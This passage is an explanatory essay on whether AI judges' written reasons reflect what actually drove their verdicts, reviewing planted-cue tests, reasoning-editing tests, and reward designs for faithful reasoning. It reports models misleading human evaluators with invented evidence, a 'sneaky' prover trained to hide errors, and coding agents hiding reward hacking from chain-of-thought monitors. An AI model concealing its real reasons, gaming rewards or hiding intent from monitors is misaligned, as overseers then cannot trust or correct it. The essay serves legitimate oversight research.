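Rationale consistency and the rate of spurious correctness would be the same for all three, because both measures compare one text with another. Agreement with human reasons therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not use human ratings or human reference explanations, since people don't know how the model reached its decision.

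Agreement is weak evidence that the judge has processed the content. In *e-SNLI*, a model that saw only one sentence from each pair predicted most labels but could explain hardly any of them. Likewise, a judge that reports the repeated hours must have read them in notice A. But a judge that chooses by length can use that information to write its reasons and still ignore it when choosing.

We can only tell whether an overseer relied on its stated reasons by changing something and checking whether the verdict changes. If the word limit produced the verdict, changing the limit should change the verdict, and changing things the reasons never mention should not.

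### Planted cues

One test is to add an irrelevant cue to the input, then check whether the verdict changes to match it and whether the reasons mention it. For the notices, the cue could be a line stating that an expert wrote A. If the judge then switches to A and praises its clear layout, its reasons omit the cue that changed its verdict.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach for written reasoning in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer always came first. Such cues lowered the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by up to 36% on a set of reasoning tasks. They read 426 explanations for answers that had followed a cue, and only one mentioned the cue.

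Models trained to reason at length are more faithful, but they still usually fail to mention what changed their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic put hints, such as a professor's suggested answer, into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning on correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on one question set and 20% on another. This is the closest available evidence on how a verdict-only reward affects faithfulness, although these models were answering questions rather than judging.

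In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran the test on judges. Six general-purpose models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The team added a line after each text that falsely labelled it, for example as written in 2025 or in 1950, and then swapped the two labels. In the table, a shift is how many percentage points more often the judge chose the first story when it had the favoured label than when the other story had it. The mention columns give the share of all reasons that referred to the label.

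| Judge | "Recent" label: shift | "Recent" label: mentioned | "Educated" label: shift | "Educated" label: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Swapping the "educated" label changed Qwen3's verdict on at least 74% of pairs. In each of those pairs, one of the two label placements must have produced a different verdict from the one Qwen3 would have given without labels. So the label decided the verdict in at least 37% of all judgments. A faithful judge should have mentioned it roughly that often, but Qwen3's reasons mentioned it in only 13% of judgments.

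The judges mentioned labels more often when they compared factual answers. Gemma referred to the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, yet the labels still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. Qwen3 also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons for the factual answers, although swapping that label hardly changed its verdicts. Counting mentions alone would therefore give credit to reasons that name a factor with little effect.

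*The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study with the same measures, found no mention of the labels in any condition. In both studies, a label's effect may partly depend on its wording. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested agents as judges and varied a planted note. A note asserting that a particular fault was present shifted the verdict far more than a request to check for it, and "definitely" had a stronger effect than "might". Notes that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler of equal length. The label studies lack this filler control.

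*Faithful or Fabricated?* tests length, the shortcut in the notice example. The researchers padded one of two summaries with redundant text and had five small judge models compare them under three prompts. With a direct prompt, 30–55% of the explanations used language that fitted the padding, presumably by treating the extra text as useful detail. When the prompt told the judges to use criteria such as accuracy and completeness, this share rose to 48–70% and the padding changed more verdicts.

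The third prompt, which separated the evidence from the choice, reduced the share to 15–26%. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the relevant passages, without giving a verdict. It then had to score the summaries from those notes alone and add up the scores. Under this prompt, padding moved at most 2% of the judge's probability towards the longer summary, compared with 4–11% under the direct prompt and 9–14% under the prompt with criteria.

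The judges using the third prompt also called most pairs of equivalent summaries a tie, which left fewer verdicts that the cue could change. But ties can't be the full explanation, because the criteria prompt also produced many of them and was the most affected. The study gives no confidence intervals, and it classified explanations by comparing their embeddings with descriptions of the cue, a method that captures meaning only roughly.

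Cue tests find only influences that someone thought to plant, so a judge that reports every false label might still leave out its preference for short responses.

### Edited reasoning

When a judge writes its reasons first, we can change the text and let the judge continue from there. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut a model's reasoning off early, inserted a mistake, paraphrased it, or replaced it with filler. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is removed, the model probably didn't need it.

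Having the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. On most tasks, larger models relied less on their written reasoning. Filler text did not reproduce the benefit of reasoning, so extra computation alone didn't explain it.

For the notices, a tester could stop the counting judge before it finishes counting and force a verdict. The tester could also change "A has 120 words" to "A has 95 words", which puts both notices within the limit. A judge that relied on the count might then choose A for its layout. But a careful judge could notice the error, recount and still choose B. That shouldn't be taken as a sign that its reasoning is unfaithful, so the tester has to read the rest of the reasoning as well as the verdict.

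The reporting judge would fail the editing test even though its reasons are accurate, because it had settled on B before writing anything. The editing test shows whether the written text affects the verdict, while the cue test and changes to the request can also detect false reports about a decision made internally. When a judge gives its verdict before its reasons, as the judges in Marioriyad's experiment did, editing the reasons cannot affect the verdict.

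Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, also distinguish text written before an answer from explanations added afterwards. They argue that even the earlier text does not reliably show how a model reaches its answer. Models that solved mazes after training on swapped traces are a clear example. A judge's reasoning can likewise affect its verdict without validly supporting it. In the study of strict false-alarm limits, for instance, reasoning led one model to rate a safe message as almost certainly unsafe.

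A model's written reasoning may be more likely to affect its answer when the task is difficult. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a Google DeepMind study that found written reasoning to be more faithful when the model needed it to complete the task. If this also holds for overseers, a judge's written reasoning should be a better guide to its verdict when it checks a long proof than when it compares the tone of two short messages.

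### Verdicts on altered inputs

A useful explanation should help a reader predict what the judge will do next. The length judge's explanation leads readers to wrongly expect a switch to A when the manager asks for at least 100 words.

Faithfulness could be measured without a reference rationale by comparing two groups of readers. One group sees the judge's verdicts and reasons, and the other sees only the verdicts. Both groups then predict the judge's verdicts on altered versions of the comparisons. The difference in their accuracy shows how much the reasons help readers predict the judge's behaviour. The alterations must change things that the reasons mention, because otherwise readers could do well by assuming that the verdict stays the same.

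In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) ran a related test of whether models such as GPT-4 behaved on altered inputs as people would expect from the models' explanations. One of the two tasks was choosing the better of two responses. The models often didn't behave as expected, and plausible explanations predicted their behaviour no better than less plausible ones. This is direct evidence from a judging task that plausibility ratings cannot replace a test of faithfulness.

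*Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) applies a similar idea to explanations of why a request was denied. An exact check changes the facts the explanation names and determines whether the request would then succeed. A true explanation can fail this check because a request may have been denied for several reasons. Suppose the manager learns that notice A lost because it exceeded the word limit, and trims it to 95 words. If the judge still prefers B because A repeats the hours, the reason was true but didn't give the manager enough information to change the verdict.

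Three language models rated 84–89% of these explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for having correct reasons, but the ratings barely separated the explanations that passed the exact check from those that failed. The area under the ROC curve was between 0.56 and 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. One grader reached 0.97 when asked whether changing exactly the named facts would get the request allowed. Developers who use a model to grade an overseer's reasons therefore need to ask it whether changing the named facts would change the decision, as well as whether the reasons are true. They also need some exact checks to test whether the grader can answer accurately.

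There is still very little evidence on how the format of training affects a judge's faithfulness, the question that matters most for choosing a format. The studies of judges described here tested models that had been prompted, but not trained, to judge. Apparently nobody has trained copies of one judge on verdicts, matched reasons, rubrics and critiques, and then compared their faithfulness with these tests. The pairs of judges that Wang and colleagues trained for *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* would be a good place to start, since the judges in each pair differ only in their reward. Altering the fault that each judge names would show whether the judge with more human-like reasons also relies more on those reasons.

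### When a reader's approval is the reward

Rewarding an overseer for approval can make it persuasive even if nobody intends that. Suppose a person accepts 90% of an overseer's right verdicts, 40% of its wrong verdicts when the reasons are plain, and 70% of its wrong verdicts when the reasons are long and confident. If the overseer is right on half of difficult comparisons, its approval rate on them is 0.5 · 90% + 0.5 · 40% = 65% with plain reasons and 80% with long, confident ones. To earn 80% approval with plain reasons, it would have to raise its accuracy from 50% to 80%, which is probably much harder to learn than a change of style.

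Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards outputs that people are likely to approve of, to train models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had between 3 and 10 minutes to evaluate each output. Training made people approve of more outputs without making the models better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong outputs rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs.

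The trained models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. They also wrote incorrect programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. The answers about passages resemble a judge's work because each gives a conclusion and an argument for it. A judge trained the same way could learn to invent faults that its readers have no time to check.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured how convincing errors affect readers' accuracy in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Eighty people decided whether factual claims were true. They were right 59% of the time without help, 73% with passages from Wikipedia and 74% with an explanation from ChatGPT. Reading explanations was quicker than reading passages. But when the explanation was wrong, accuracy fell to 35%, compared with 49% for people who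 judged the same claims without help.

ChatGPT had no special training to persuade the participants in that experiment. Its explanations also gave a verdict, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. But it does show why average accuracy is a poor way to decide whether an overseer's explanations are safe to rely on. If people consult the overseer mainly on cases too difficult for them, they often won't be able to tell when it is wrong.

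Reasons can also mislead a model that reads them. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that visible reasoning misled models judging whether an answer was correct, even when the answer was their own. So the incentive to persuade remains when a model's approval replaces human approval, as it does in many methods for rewarding reasons.

### Training for checkability

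*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result. A large model, the prover, solved grade-school maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, learned to predict whether each solution was correct. The prover earned reward for solutions that the verifier accepted, if they were correct in its helpful role or incorrect in its sneaky role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated.

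As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time, who had played no part in training, became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's, so the same process also produced a model that was good at hiding errors. When the team trained a prover only for correct answers, its solutions became harder for people to check. The helpful prover's solutions were easier to check, but its accuracy improved only about half as much.

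The main difference from Wen's experiment is that Kirchner's helpful prover had to be right to earn a high reward, while Wen's models could earn one for a wrong answer that looked right. Kirchner's verifier learned from known answers and from deliberate attempts to fool it. A developer could train a judge in the same way, rewarding one version for arguing for right verdicts and another for arguing for wrong ones. This would need a set of comparisons with reliable verdicts and a verifier that can check the claims in the arguments. Such checks are possible for a proof or a program, but when the comparison is between two stories, a claim like "the ending feels rushed" may be impossible to settle.

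Checkable reasons can still be unfaithful. Anyone can verify the length judge's statement that A breaks the limit, although the limit did not affect its verdict. DeepSeek's second checker has the same weakness, because it tests whether the reported faults exist, not whether they led the verifier to its score.

### What happens when training scores the reasoning

Developers can also have a monitor read a model's written reasoning and lower the reward when it finds bad behaviour. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI study of coding agents that cheated on their tests, found that this made the agents more capable and better behaved as long as training pressure was light. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, a commentary on the study, reports that under stronger pressure the models learned to write reasoning that hid their intent.

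Google found a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means a way of earning the reward without doing the task as intended, which is broader than a feature that predicts a verdict. The run was small and not part of any production model, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

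During training, terms related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Yet features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts never mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that penalizing the reasoning caused the drop in mentions.

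If the 26% rise reflects the actual number of shortcuts, 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 by the end. Those not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Most shortcuts were therefore still visible in the reasoning at the end, probably in fewer or less obvious words. A monitor that searched for the usual terms would have made the behaviour look much better than it was.

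The result may partly reflect abilities particular to Gemini. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the Google passage and notes that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning. But Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes several such accidents at Anthropic also.

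Google measured a policy, so applying the result to an overseer requires an argument. The rewards for good reasons described earlier don't explicitly penalize mentioning a shortcut, but they have much the same effect. Suppose the length judge truthfully writes that it picked B for being shorter. This matches neither point on the human checklist, so its reward under the combined method is 0. If it instead writes that A breaks the limit, it matches one of the two points and earns 0.5 for the same verdict. Training therefore shifts probability from the truthful reason to the plausible one, because the reward doesn't depend on which reason produced the verdict.

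The problem could be less serious for judges, because a judge's shortcut earns reward only when it leads to the right verdict, whereas the policy in Google's run could presumably still earn reward by taking the shortcut. As with the length rule, the cases where the shortcut fails push the judge towards a better method, unless the shortcut is almost always right.

The second difference is that writing better reasons can change how a judge decides. To write that A has 120 words, a judge has to get the count, which it can then use in its verdict. The combined reward in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* also made verdicts more accurate, so it changed more than the explanations. In *R-Align*, by contrast, rewarding reasons made spurious correctness much rarer on HelpSteer3 but barely changed accuracy. Training may have mostly changed the explanations, or the judges may have switched to better reasons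 that usually led to the same verdicts. Only tests on altered inputs could distinguish these two possibilities.

Third, a judge can reason privately before it writes the reasons for its readers. If the reward depends only on the final reasons, it puts less direct pressure on the private reasoning, and developers can compare the two for signs of a hidden shortcut. Google's comparison run gives some support for keeping the two separate. This safeguard may not last, since the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

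### Rewarding reliance on reasons

A few methods try to reward the connection between reasons and answers. In *CoRA*, Xiong and colleagues had a language model score how well a rationale supported the answer that followed, without showing it the right answer. The reward was

R = A · (1 + λT) − γ · (1 − A) · C − β · max(C − Q, 0)

A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the model's confidence in its answer, and Q is the support score. T is higher when confidence and support are both high and close together, and λ, γ and β are fixed weights. The last term penalises confidence that exceeds the support in the rationale. Training reduced the average gap between confidence and support by up to 26.51%. But the length judge could still earn the full reward, because its reasons strongly support its choice of B. The method measures whether the reasons are sufficient for the answer, which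 is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

*Why2Speak* (2026) describes a reward based on the editing test, for a model that decides whether to intervene:

r = correct · (1 + 0.3 · dep)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and "dep" is 1 if the full reasoning leads to a different decision than the reasoning cut short, and 0 otherwise. A right decision earns 1.3 if it depended on the full reasoning and 1 if it did not.

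When a judge picks one of two responses, and its final verdict is right but differs from its verdict after truncated reasoning, the earlier verdict must have been wrong. Under this reward, such a judge could therefore earn the bonus by making its earlier verdicts worse. The reporting judge would never earn the bonus on the notices, although its reasons are true and it bases its verdicts on them.

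*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) uses planted influences instead. One call to a language model reads only the reasoning and predicts whether the influence affected the answer. A separate call reads only the answer and determines whether it did. These are the rewards, applied to a judge that sees a false label on notice A:

| What the judge does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the label, and its reasoning shows this | +4 |
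| Follows the label, but its reasoning does not show this | −2 |
| Ignores the label, but its reasoning suggests that it followed it | −2 |
| Ignores the label, and its reasoning shows no influence | 0 |

This discourages both kinds of unfaithful reasoning found in Marioriyad's experiment. But the judge gets the highest reward by following the label openly, and the method has no separate reward for accuracy. For an overseer, a correct verdict would have to be worth more than 4 points to outweigh this incentive. Developers could also remove the advantage of following the label by reducing the +4 to 0 and keeping the penalties.

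Either version would train a judge to report influences that its developers had planted. The length judge instead learned its preference from the training data, and nobody has yet tested whether either version would make a judge report a shortcut learned that way.
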